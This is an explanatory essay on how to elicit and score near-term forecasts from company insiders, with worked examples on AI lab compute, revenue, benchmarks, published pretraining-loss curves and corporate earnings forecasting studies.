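# Eliciting near-term growth and deployment forecasts from insiders

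## What counts as an insider forecast, and what it must beat

Insider forecasting means asking the people who build, fund or run a project what will happen to it, usually within about two years, and recording their answers as probabilities. Companies ask their own sales staff and engineers, power-grid operators ask the developers of new plants, and researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) ask employees of the laboratories that train the largest models. Anyone can produce a *trend baseline* without insiders' help by extending published figures, so an insider forecast is worth collecting only when it improves on that baseline.

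In January 2026, someone might have asked how much computing capacity OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, would have running a year later. AI companies often state capacity as the electric power their data centers can draw, in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

OpenAI's chief financial officer published the company's capacity for three years in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026): 0.2 GW for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and about 1.9 GW for 2025. Capacity therefore grew 9.5-fold in two years, or about 3.1-fold a year, and another year at that pace would bring it to about 5.9 GW. Three points make a weak trend, and the research group Epoch AI warns in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the evidence is too thin for stable trendlines. Growth is faster when measured in computing power rather than electricity,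 at around fourfold a year by Epoch AI's estimate, because newer chips do more work per watt.

A forecaster could instead ignore OpenAI's history and use a *base rate*, which is how often similar projects finish on time. Sightline Climate (2026), a firm that sells data on energy projects, found that 26% of the data center capacity due in 2025 ran late. Suppose OpenAI's suppliers had announced 4 GW of new capacity for 2026 (the figure is invented). Taking off 26% leaves about 3 GW, and the 1.9 GW already running brings the total to 4.9 GW. However, Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) gives the 26% as a share of 110 projects, not of capacity, and the two shares differ if large sites run late more often than small ones. It is also hard to choose the right comparison group. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter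 Capacity Is Canceled*, objected that Sightline's list leans toward big, publicly announced projects by inexperienced developers. They sell a competing dataset, but they are right that a delay rate from such a list would be too high for a company whose sites already have equipment on order.

Another approach is to ask the people doing the building. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's internal forecast was "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW at the end of the year, capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year, reaching roughly 4.8 GW at the end of 2026. The past trend would reach 18 GW by the end of 2027, so on this reading the company expects to grow much more slowly than it has so far. However, Quartz (2026) reported that a memo OpenAI sent to investors in April 2026 used the same "low-double-digit" phrase for capacity "within a year". The trend would reach only about 8 GW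 by April 2027, so with that date the forecast would be optimistic relative to the trend rather than pessimistic.

### Who is an insider

An *insider* is someone whose work on or near a project gives them unpublished information about it, such as the site engineer, the lender's inspector, or the utility planner who schedules the grid connection. A *subject expert* knows the field but doesn't have that access. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst lists what investors should look for in the share-sale filing of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival: how much of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 it has already contracted, how much is under construction, and when the power will come on. A few people at Anthropic and its suppliers could have answered from memory. Knuhtsen and his co-authors are subject experts, though a borderline case, because satellite images and permit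 filings let them see much that no company has announced.

People are insiders only on the projects they have access to, not on the whole industry. OpenAI's April memo also contained figures for Anthropic, 1.4 GW in 2025 and 7 to 8 GW by the end of 2027. OpenAI's staff are outsiders to Anthropic and also compete with it.

A *professional forecaster* is skilled with probabilities and has a scored record, but usually lacks an insider's access. The best known are the "superforecasters", whom psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project selected as the top 2% of more than 3,000 people.

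Company spokespeople are the easiest to mistake for insiders, but they state the company's position, and an insider forecast has to be the person's own belief. Oracle told reporters that every data center it was developing for OpenAI was "moving forward on time", while construction executives described a shortage of electricians and pipe fitters at the sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40 percent of AI data center*. The spokesperson may well have had the same information as the executives. One person can be both spokesperson and insider. Friar has as much access as anyone at OpenAI, but what she publishes on the company's website as finance chief is a company statement. She might answer a confidential questionnaire quite differently.

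### Forecasts, targets, plans and commitments

Suppose a manager says, "We will have 12 gigawatts running by the end of 2027." The OTexts textbook chapter *Forecasting, planning and goals* defines forecasting as "predicting the future as accurately as possible", given all available information, and goals as "what you would like to have happen". The manager's 12 GW could be a forecast, meaning a best judgment after allowing for what could go wrong, or a goal, or target, that management wants to reach and may have set high to hurry people along.

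A *plan* is the set of actions meant to produce the result, such as building six 2 GW sites, each on its own construction schedule. A plan's total is usually the result if nothing is delayed. If each of the six sites has an 80% chance of opening on time, and delays are independent, the chance that all six do is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about one in four. The manager can therefore expect each site to open on time and still be wrong to offer the plan's total as a forecast.

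A *commitment* is a promise to somebody who can enforce it, such as a customer or a lender. It makes the promised outcome more likely, because money and penalties depend on delivery, but it binds only the party that made it. Friar writes that computing capacity requires commitments "made years in advance", and those are largely promises by OpenAI to pay, which do not oblige an electrical transformer factory to ship on time.

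Reports often blur these meanings. Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, reports from the April memo that OpenAI is "planning 30GW by 2030", while Quartz writes that OpenAI "foresees" the same 30 GW. In May, Epoch AI wrote that OpenAI's president had testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. By September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) stated that OpenAI "has committed" to roughly that sum.

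An interviewer can usually tell a forecast from a target by asking a follow-up question, such as "What chance do you give to ending below 12 GW?" A manager who answers "about half" has made a forecast, while one who answers "90%" was quoting a target. Scoring the likely miss of that target as a forecasting error would measure the company's ambition, not what the manager knew.

### Ranges and scores

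A single number doesn't show how sure the forecaster is, so people who run elicitations ask for *quantiles*. The 5% quantile is a value that the forecaster gives the outcome a 5% chance of falling below. The 50% quantile is the *median*, which the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below, and the 5% and 95% quantiles bound a *90% range*. An insider might answer the OpenAI question with 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of 3.5, 4.8 and 6.5 GW. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) uses the same format for existing quantities that companies don't disclose. Its median for OpenAI at the end of 2025 is about 1.74 million H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many Nvidia H100 chips), with a 90% range from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

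*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Nobody can check it on one answer. Over 20 questions, though, a calibrated forecaster should see about one outcome below the 5% quantile, nine between there and the median, nine between the median and the 95% quantile, and one above. The statistician Roger Cooke built this check into his Classical Model, a widely used procedure for scoring expert panels on questions with known answers. The calibration score, as *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) defines it, is the p-value of a likelihood-ratio test. The test statistic is

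2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where N is the number of questions, pᵢ the share of outcomes that should land in each bin (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05) and sᵢ the share that did. Suppose the 20 outcomes land 4, 6, 6 and 4. The statistic comes to 12.4, and the usual chi-squared approximation turns that into a p-value of about 0.006. A calibrated forecaster would very rarely do so badly by luck.

That calculation assumes the questions are independent, which is a poor assumption for a single company's projects. If 20 questions concern 20 data centers and one transformer shortage delays them all, a well-calibrated insider can appear badly calibrated because of a single surprise. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* is about this problem.

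An insider can also appear well calibrated by giving very wide ranges. Someone who always says "between 1 and 100 GW" will rarely be wrong, but the forecasts will be useless. The second measure is therefore *informativeness*, which is how narrow the stated ranges are compared with a wide reference range. Epoch AI's 90% range for the computing power of SpaceXAI runs from 551,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, so the top is 1.3 times the bottom. For Google DeepMind the ratio is 2.5, because outsiders cannot tell how Google divides its chips between the laboratory and the rest of the business. Cooke notes in Resources, the magazine of the institute Resources for the Future, that the experts with the narrowest ranges are often the less accurate ones.

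For yes-or-no questions the common measure is the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it did not. Lower is better. For an engineer who gives an 80% chance that a site will have power by June:

Power arrives: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
Power does not arrive: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25, a useful mark for ignorance.

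Cooke dislikes the Brier score because it mixes accuracy with informativeness, and a small example supports the complaint. Suppose ten sites are due and seven open on time. One forecaster gave every site 70%, which is perfectly calibrated, and has an average score of 0.21. Another gave 60% to each of the seven that opened and 30% to each of the three that did not. Those probabilities are badly calibrated, since all the "60%" sites opened, but this forecaster gets a better average, 0.14, for distinguishing the good sites from the bad. This seems a reason to report calibration alongside the Brier score when judging insiders, but hardly a reason to drop the Brier score, because distinguishing good sites from bad is most of what one hopes insiders can do.

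### Testing whether insiders add anything

The simplest comparison is the *skill score*:

skill = 1 − (insider error ÷ baseline error)

A skill score of 0 means the forecast is no better than the trend, 1 means it is perfect, and a negative score means it is worse than the trend. If insiders forecast 4.8 GW for the end of 2026, the trend gives 5.9 GW, and the true figure is 5.2 GW, the errors are 0.4 and 0.7 GW and the skill score is 1 − 0.4/0.7, or 0.43. A score on one question could easily be luck, so the errors should be averaged over many questions. When quantities grow several-fold a year, it is better to compare logarithms, because otherwise the latest and largest figures dominate the average.

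Whoever runs the test should choose the baseline as carefully as they choose the insiders, because a weak baseline can make unskilled forecasters look skilled. They should fix the series, the unit and the fitting rule beforehand, and use only figures that were public on the day the insiders answered.

Even a fair skill score can mislead, because it treats the two forecasts as rivals for one job when a user is free to combine them. The better test is a regression of the outcomes on both:

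log(outcome) = a + b × log(trend) + c × log(insider) + error

If c is clearly above zero, the insiders' answers contain information that the trend lacks, though they can still be less accurate than the trend on their own. This can happen when insiders have a steady *optimism bias*, meaning they sincerely overestimate how well their own projects will go. Insiders whose forecasts are always 30% too high will have a very poor skill score, but the constant a absorbs this fixed error, and c reflects whatever they know about which projects are ahead.

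The other way involves no bias at all. Let t be the typical size of the trend's error, s the typical size of the insiders' error and r the correlation between the two. The weight on the insiders that makes the combined error smallest is

(t² − r t s) ÷ (t² + s² − 2 r t s)

and it is positive whenever r is less than t/s. Say the insiders' errors are half as large again as the trend's (t = 1, s = 1.5) and only weakly related to them (r = 0.2). Alone, the insiders have a skill score of −0.5, and many managers would stop asking them. The best weight on their forecast is nevertheless 0.26, and the combination has an error about 10% smaller than the trend's. Compare an insider who looks up the published chart and adds a private hunch with nothing behind it. Such a person's errors follow the trend's so closely that r equals t/s exactly, and the weight drops to zero.

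The regression's main weakness for AI is that it needs a lot of data. Each company produces only one year-end figure a year. Splitting the question by site, quarter or company yields more observations, but a chip shortage affects many of them at once, so forty answers may carry only as much information as ten independent ones. When something grows fast, the trend and insider forecasts also rise together, which makes it hard to separate b from c. A few successful forecasts in a single boom year would not settle whether c is above zero.

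### Where the practice comes from

Formal *expert elicitation* uses "formal procedures for obtaining and combining expert judgments" (Colson and Cooke, 2018, *Expert Elicitation*). It began at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, whose Delphi studies drew wide notice in the 1960s. In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then revise their own, usually over several rounds. The method kept loud or senior people from dominating, but it included no check on whether the group was right.

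Nuclear engineers had to put probabilities on accidents that had almost never happened, so agreement among experts was not enough. The 1975 American reactor safety study, led by Norman Rasmussen, documented each step of its elicitation for outside review, and reviewers could see how much the experts disagreed. In 1991, Cooke's Classical Model added questions with known answers to score the experts. Across 33 applications between 2006 and early 2015, Colson and Cooke found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, although combinations of their judgments that gave more weight to better scorers did well. Energy researchers meanwhile used similar surveys to ask how fast solar panels, batteries and wind turbines would get cheaper.

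These panels consisted largely of subject experts, and organizers mostly turned to them where data were scarce. There was often no data series to extrapolate, so the panels' forecasts were seldom judged against an extrapolation. Energy technology, with its long records of falling costs, was a partial exception, and AI is a much larger one.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers then checked and revised, explains why AI surveys have been an unsteady reference point. The median date AI researchers gave for machines outperforming people at every task was 2060 in a 2022 survey and 2047 a year later. The 2023 respondents also put the "full automation of labor", a similar-sounding milestone, at 2116. Nobody has a track record of forecasting events of that kind.

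Published series look solid by comparison. Sarma and colleagues cite figures showing that the computation used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, and that the length of software task AI agents can complete half the time, as measured by the evaluation group METR, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Anyone can download such figures, extrapolate them and have the forecast tested publicly within a year, which is roughly what one wants from a rival forecast. But extrapolation assumes continuity, so it gives no warning of a breakthrough or a stall. When one is coming, the people working on the project will often have seen signs of it before any published figure changes.

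## What people close to a project know that published data do not show

An insider usually adds one of four kinds of unpublished information to a forecast: a more recent value of the quantity being forecast, work already planned or under way, an obstacle that outsiders haven't heard of, or a result the company hasn't released. All of this information goes out of date, some of it within weeks, and it matters less for longer-range forecasts.

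### How long private information stays useful

Every published figure is somewhat old, and how much its age matters depends on growth. If a quantity multiplies by g each year and the latest public figure is L months old, the true value is already higher by a factor of

g^(L/12)

When the latest published revenue figure is four months old, current revenue is about 1.6% higher at a steelmaker growing 5% a year and 44% higher at an AI company whose revenue triples every year. The person who closes the monthly accounts can correct this error, but that advantage lasts only until the company publishes its next figure. The correction also matters less at longer horizons, because a wrong starting value puts the forecast off by the same factor in every year, while the error from a wrong growth rate compounds and eventually exceeds it.

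Knowing what work is under way helps insiders forecast only about as far ahead as that work takes to finish. Outside estimates usually put the largest AI training runs at three to four months, according to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment thread on the discussion site LessWrong. In January, a laboratory's employees would therefore already know which large models could be ready by April, because those runs have started. Two or three more runs could follow by the next January, but perhaps nobody has designed them yet. Data centers take longer to build, so knowing what is under construction helps with forecasts further ahead, but outsiders can see building sites too. A contributor to another LessWrong discussion, *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, expected the growth in training computation to continue until 2026 because 1 GW campuses such as OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas, would be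 finished then.

Knowing about an obstacle helps a forecaster only until the obstacle is removed, and insiders may not know when that will happen. gw calls it common knowledge that OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Someone who knew this would have been right to expect little from OpenAI's pretraining in 2025. By the spring of 2026 the same expectation would have been badly wrong, because OpenAI had apparently solved the problem and the delayed improvements arrived together. A known obstacle can therefore be a reason to lower this year's forecast and, if delayed improvements accumulate, to raise next year's.

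Insiders may also know that a popular measure overstates what the technology can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the length of tasks AI could complete in real work inside OpenAI and Google with the length implied by outsiders' extrapolations. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated length was 33 times what OpenAI measured internally and 41 times what Google measured. The extrapolation could still be right about benchmarks, because their tasks are tidier than real research. But anyone who used it to forecast how much work AI would take over inside OpenAI would have greatly overestimated the amount, and the company's own engineers could have corrected them.

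Unreleased results help insiders forecast until they are released, and for some of that time they come close to answering the forecast question directly. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that a chart Anthropic published in December 2026 includes three unreleased models, dated August, September and November. The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. Staff who have tested it can probably say a good deal about what Anthropic will be selling next spring, but much less about 2028, when the models on sale will be ones nobody has trained yet.

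### What a stale starting value cost the AI Digest forecasters

One survey allows a rough estimate of how much a more recent starting value helps a forecaster. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year, and 421 took part. Epoch AI, which analyzed the results with AI Digest and another group, describes the respondents as fairly junior. Of the 421, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its posts on X and its newsletter. A few may have worked at the companies concerned, but most were outsiders.

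In one question, respondents forecast the combined annualized revenue (roughly, the latest month's revenue times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion, 1.9 times as much. The survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, but its OpenAI part dated from August 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion.

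From $4.7 billion, the median forecast implies 3.40-fold growth. Actual growth from $6.4 billion was 4.75-fold. The error therefore splits into two factors:

Stale baseline: 6.4 ÷ 4.7 = 1.36
Growth: 4.75 ÷ 3.40 = 1.40
Together: 1.36 × 1.40 = 1.90

The old figure accounts for a little under half of the forecast error on a logarithmic scale. Someone in OpenAI's finance department could have corrected that part in a minute by giving the December figure, and the median would then have been about $21.8 billion.

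This split assumes that respondents multiplied the figure in front of them by a growth factor, and that they would have applied the same factor to the correct figure. I​t may not hold. According to Epoch AI, many respondents were extrapolating growth of two- to threefold a year, which is less than 3.4. Perhaps the careful ones noticed that the OpenAI figure was from August and allowed for 16 months of growth instead of 12. At 2.5-fold a year, 16 months of growth turns $4.7 billion into almost exactly $16 billion, and 2.5 times $6.4 billion is also $16 billion. On that reading the stale baseline did no harm and the whole 1.9-fold error came from growth. A third possibility is that some people forecast total revenue for the year, a lower number, by mistake. Of the 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue, two to the full year, and the other 22 were too vague to classify.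 (The $6.4 billion also leaves out xAI, so true growth was slightly lower than 4.75-fold.)

If the even split is roughly right and the growth rate is wrong by the same factor of 1.40 every year, the stale baseline accounts for 65% of the error in a forecast six months ahead, 48% at one year and about a quarter at three years. A better starting value therefore matters less in longer forecasts, so an insider who knows the current figure but has no special insight into growth is mainly useful for forecasting the next two or three quarters.

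Respondents made better forecasts of scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems for AI models. The last column of the table gives the share of their 80% ranges that contained the outcome.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
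| SWE-bench Verified (real software issues) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

Only 57.7% of the revenue ranges contained the outcome. All 111 concern a single surprising year, so this is weak evidence that the respondents were badly calibrated in general. But the contrast with the benchmarks fits Epoch AI's suggestion that people forecast real-world effects less well partly because they have less good data to extrapolate. Developers publish benchmark scores with nearly every new model, whereas private companies' revenue figures come out late and irregularly. Insiders should therefore have most to add on quantities, such as revenue, for which published data are poorest.

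Forecasts for Cybench were further off than for any other benchmark. Some respondents expected companies to withhold high scores, since a model that wins hacking competitions invites scrutiny. They were guessing at a publication policy that company staff could have described. Similarly, the survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for AI persuasion, but nobody could score the answers because OpenAI dropped the category in April. Employees revising the risk framework presumably expected the change.

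FrontierMath provides something close to an experiment on the value of inside information. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual outcome before the announcement and about 10% above it afterward. OpenAI's researchers knew o3's score before the public did, and this evidence suggests that knowing it would have removed most of an outsider's error but introduced a smaller one in the opposite direction. The 24% came from OpenAI's own testing, while the survey question used Epoch AI's, in which o3 never scored above 18.7%. An insider who knows the internal score still has to convert it to the measure used to resolve the question.

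### Two laboratories publish their training loss

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a record of *pretraining loss*, which previously only insiders could see. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts each next *token* (a word or part of a word) in text it has never seen. The loss on one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and pretraining loss is the average over all the tokens. A lower loss means better predictions. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. With invented probabilities, if a model that has read "I really like" gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.5, the loss on that word is 0.69. If the probability is 0.25, the loss is 1.39.

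OpenAI's chief scientist published the first record on November 22, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). It covers 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on code from OpenAI's own codebase that had been kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), by three METR researchers, fits two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then at a rate of about 0.156 a year, which is 7.1 times as fast. This means the geometric average of the probability that OpenAI's models gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year until February 2026 and at a rate of 17% a year after that.

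The factor of seven is imprecise, since METR gives a range of four to ten depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The philosopher Toby Ord has worried that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that but notes two reasons for caution: OpenAI has changed how its models split text into tokens, and the set of held-out code is small. Still, an artifact would have to be large to explain why loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then dropped a long way within a year.

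OpenAI's private chart alone would not have helped a forecaster much in January 2026, because it would have given them only a more recent starting value. Extending the old line gives a fall of less than 0.02 between February and November, whereas METR's newer line falls by about 0.12. The most valuable private information here was about the models in training, which a forecaster needed to know about to predict the break.

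Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 with the company's own curve, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already declining before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies tested their models on different text, so their loss levels can't be compared directly.

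Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish also said that people generally overestimate how much computation the company uses, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that this total includes the later stages of training as well as pretraining. A reply in the same thread suggests that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more.

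This affects any trend baseline built on computation. Part of the "published" series for Anthropic consisted of outsiders' guesses, which were too high. A forecaster who relied on them would have credited bigger training runs with gains that came from better methods, and might then have predicted a slowdown as soon as computing power grew more slowly. McCandlish instead thinks progress could speed up even if training runs don't grow much, because AI is doing more of the research on methods.

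### What outsiders could have worked out, and when

Outsiders had known for some time that OpenAI tracked this number. According to the notes in *GPT 4.5*, when OpenAI researchers publicly discussed how they made GPT-4.5, they called the internal codebase their best held-out test and joked that "a model is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code). They did not give the values.

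gw argues that public remarks largely explain the break anyway. Around March 2026, very close to the bend in METR's chart, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described a model known as Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. People who followed the industry also knew about OpenAI's earlier trouble with pretraining. On this account OpenAI fixed its pretraining, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then trained a few progressively larger models on computing capacity it had already built up. gw doesn't insist that this is true, only that it is the explanation others have to beat, and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

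If gw is right, an alert outsider could have expected a large improvement in pretraining about eight months before the loss data came out, but couldn't have known its size, since "two years of research" doesn't translate into a number. Staff watching Spud's training would have had that number as the run progressed, probably by the winter of 2025–26 given three to four months per run. gw also had the advantage of writing after METR's chart appeared. Executives often praise upcoming models, and anyone who had treated every such remark as a sign of a sevenfold acceleration would usually have been wrong. A forecast dated April 2026 would be much better evidence that outsiders could have predicted the improvement.

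Inside knowledge could also have misled forecasters. If an OpenAI employee had known in March that loss was falling seven times faster, the obvious forecast would have been a sharp upward break in benchmark results. But the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's own index, which each combine many benchmarks into one score, show no break in early 2026.

METR offered a possible explanation on December 5, in a research note that it describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. As Techkoll summarizes it, models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of written reasoning, and the balance between the two has shifted over time at OpenAI. Both indices let a model write as much as it needs, so progress in using output can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica,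 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. If the explanation is right, reinforcement learning kept the indices rising while loss was flat, and better pretraining later accounted for some of the gains. This is still a hypothesis, but it means that an employee who knows the loss would also need the reinforcement learning results to forecast benchmark scores.

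Outsiders had more evidence about Anthropic. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR spent about eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026 examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The blogger nostalgebraist replied in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread opened in 2024) that a twofold break in late 2025 is visible in the ordinary ECI, which uses public models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the public scores could also be read as a single jump at the Mythos model, with the same rate of progress before and after, but that the unreleased models rule this reading out. He also points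 out that Anthropic's document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 had given a speedup of at least 1.5-fold six weeks earlier, while the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15- to 1.3-fold for the year. These estimates don't all measure quite the same thing, but by late September a careful reader could have inferred much of what METR found inside Anthropic.

The cause of the speedup was harder to see from outside, and it matters more for the next forecast. METR attributes most of the speedup to AI helping with the research, which could produce further acceleration as the AI improves. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got the same one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had in 2024, about a year later. In that case the faster pace should continue but not increase further. Public scores fit both explanations so far. Anthropic's researchers can judge far better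 because they know when they scaled up reinforcement learning and by how much.

### Publishing the data instead of asking

If a laboratory publishes its internal figures, forecasters don't have to ask employees for them or worry about whether the answers are honest. Anthropic proposed doing this regularly in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, September 17, 2026) covered the proposal. The company wants to report how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how it divides its computing power among uses. It has published a first set of figures and plans to have evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company and monitor the numbers.

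Two of these would be directly useful for near-term forecasts. The division of computing power helps forecast upcoming models, because computing power used for training this quarter shows up in models some months later. The share of research done by AI bears on whether progress will speed up, which METR and nostalgebraist disagree about. The figures on oversight matter for safety but are of little use for forecasting growth.

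Laboratories rarely publish their internal data, partly because doing so can help competitors. Pachocki writes that the loss data give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs this. McCandlish said much the same about Anthropic's computation figures. Tom Davidson, who studies whether AI research could accelerate itself, has to guess how companies measure improvements in their training methods. He thinks they probably take these measurements every few months, and in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) he asks them to publish the results.

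METR reviewed unpublished data from Anthropic and published its conclusions, but Anthropic could remove anything confidential. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for them. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment of that evidence. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain about it.

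That uncertainty is a reason to keep asking people even when the data are public. A loss curve gives a current value and perhaps some unreleased results, but not the odds that the next training run will fail or that a bad safety test will delay a release. People on the project have opinions about both. A forecast can also reveal less to competitors than the data behind it. If an engineer gives a new model a 70% chance of passing some benchmark score by June, competitors learn something, but much less than they would from the training curve.

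Regular publication would also make the trend baseline harder to beat, because outsiders would extrapolate from newer and better figures. The effect would be greater with a shorter delay before publication. Anthropic's December chart included a model from the previous month, which leaves insiders little advantage in knowing the starting value. They would have a large advantage if the figures came out only once a year.

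Anthropic evidently makes near-term forecasts of its own, since the internal material it let METR see included "forecasts of a future model's metrics". If it published each forecast after the model had come out, competitors would learn almost nothing new, and outsiders could check how well Anthropic's insiders predict their own work.

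## How insiders compare with outside forecasts in companies and research projects

AI companies rarely publish their internal forecasts in a form that outsiders can score. But researchers have scored forecasts by company managers, ordinary employees, medical investigators and defense contractors, and these insiders did well in some studies and very badly in others. Managers of American factories predicted their plants' results better than statistical models did. Clinical trial investigators predicted whether their trials would finish on time so poorly that answering "50%" to every question would have halved their error.

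### Earnings and sales

Listed companies often forecast their own annual earnings per share, and outside analysts publish rival forecasts. *Do Managers Always Know Better?* (Hutton, Lee and Shu, 2012) compared the accuracy of the two. Analysts were more accurate for companies whose fortunes move with economic factors such as gross domestic product and energy costs. Managers were more accurate when earnings depended on decisions that outsiders would struggle to anticipate, such as when a company had unusually large inventories, spare capacity or a current loss. If a manufacturer has a warehouse full of unsold goods, its managers know whether they are about to cut prices, while analysts have to guess. The two groups did about equally well on industry-wide conditions, even though many people regard analysts as industry specialists.

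Trueman points out in *A Theoretical Investigation into the Relative Accuracy of Management and Analyst Earnings* that managers' forecasts are often at least as accurate as the ones analysts release later. This makes the managers' record more impressive, because the analysts could have copied the managers' number. But managers also have some influence over the result. A company that is about to miss its forecast can postpone an expense until January, which makes the forecast more accurate even though the managers didn't know any more about the business. An engineer who forecasts when a data center will start running can't make the forecast come true this way if the site has no power.

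Managers' earnings forecasts become more accurate relative to analysts' in downturns, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Economic Downturns and the Informativeness of Management Earnings Forecasts* (2021). This later result complicates the finding about the wider economy, because one would expect managers to lose ground to analysts when events outside the company matter most. The researchers' explanation is that managers can better infer what a downturn will do to their own earnings. Analysts may be better at predicting the recession itself, but once it has arrived, it is more useful to know which customers will stop ordering, and managers are better placed to know that.

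Most firms have no analysts following them. *Surveying business uncertainty* (Altig, Barrero and colleagues, 2022) collected forecasts from executives at about 1,750 American firms of many kinds, covering their own firms' sales growth, employment and investment over the next year. Each executive gave five possible outcomes and a probability for each. Expected growth strongly predicted actual growth, and executives who expressed more uncertainty made larger errors. However, the study did not compare these forecasts with any others. Firms that grew last year often grow this year, so simply extending last year's figure would also have predicted growth.

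*Business-Level Expectations and Uncertainty* compares managers' forecasts with statistical models fitted to historical data. It uses similar five-point questions, which the US Census Bureau put to managers of manufacturing plants, and checks the answers against the bureau's later records. The managers' expectations predicted outcomes better than the models did. Of all the evidence from ordinary business, this comes closest to showing that insiders beat a trend baseline. Forecasts were more accurate at plants that made more use of predictive computing and structured management, and in firms that left more decisions to the plants. But the managers' ranges for sales growth were much too narrow for how widely outcomes varied. This suggests keeping the middle of each range and widening both ends when using such forecasts.

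At Ford, employees forecast sales by trading in a *prediction market*, where contracts pay out depending on the outcome, so the price serves as a forecast. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied markets at Ford, Google and a third company they call Firm X. In the working paper (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013), they identify Firm X as Koch Industries, a producer of fuels, chemicals and building materials, and give the detailed results.

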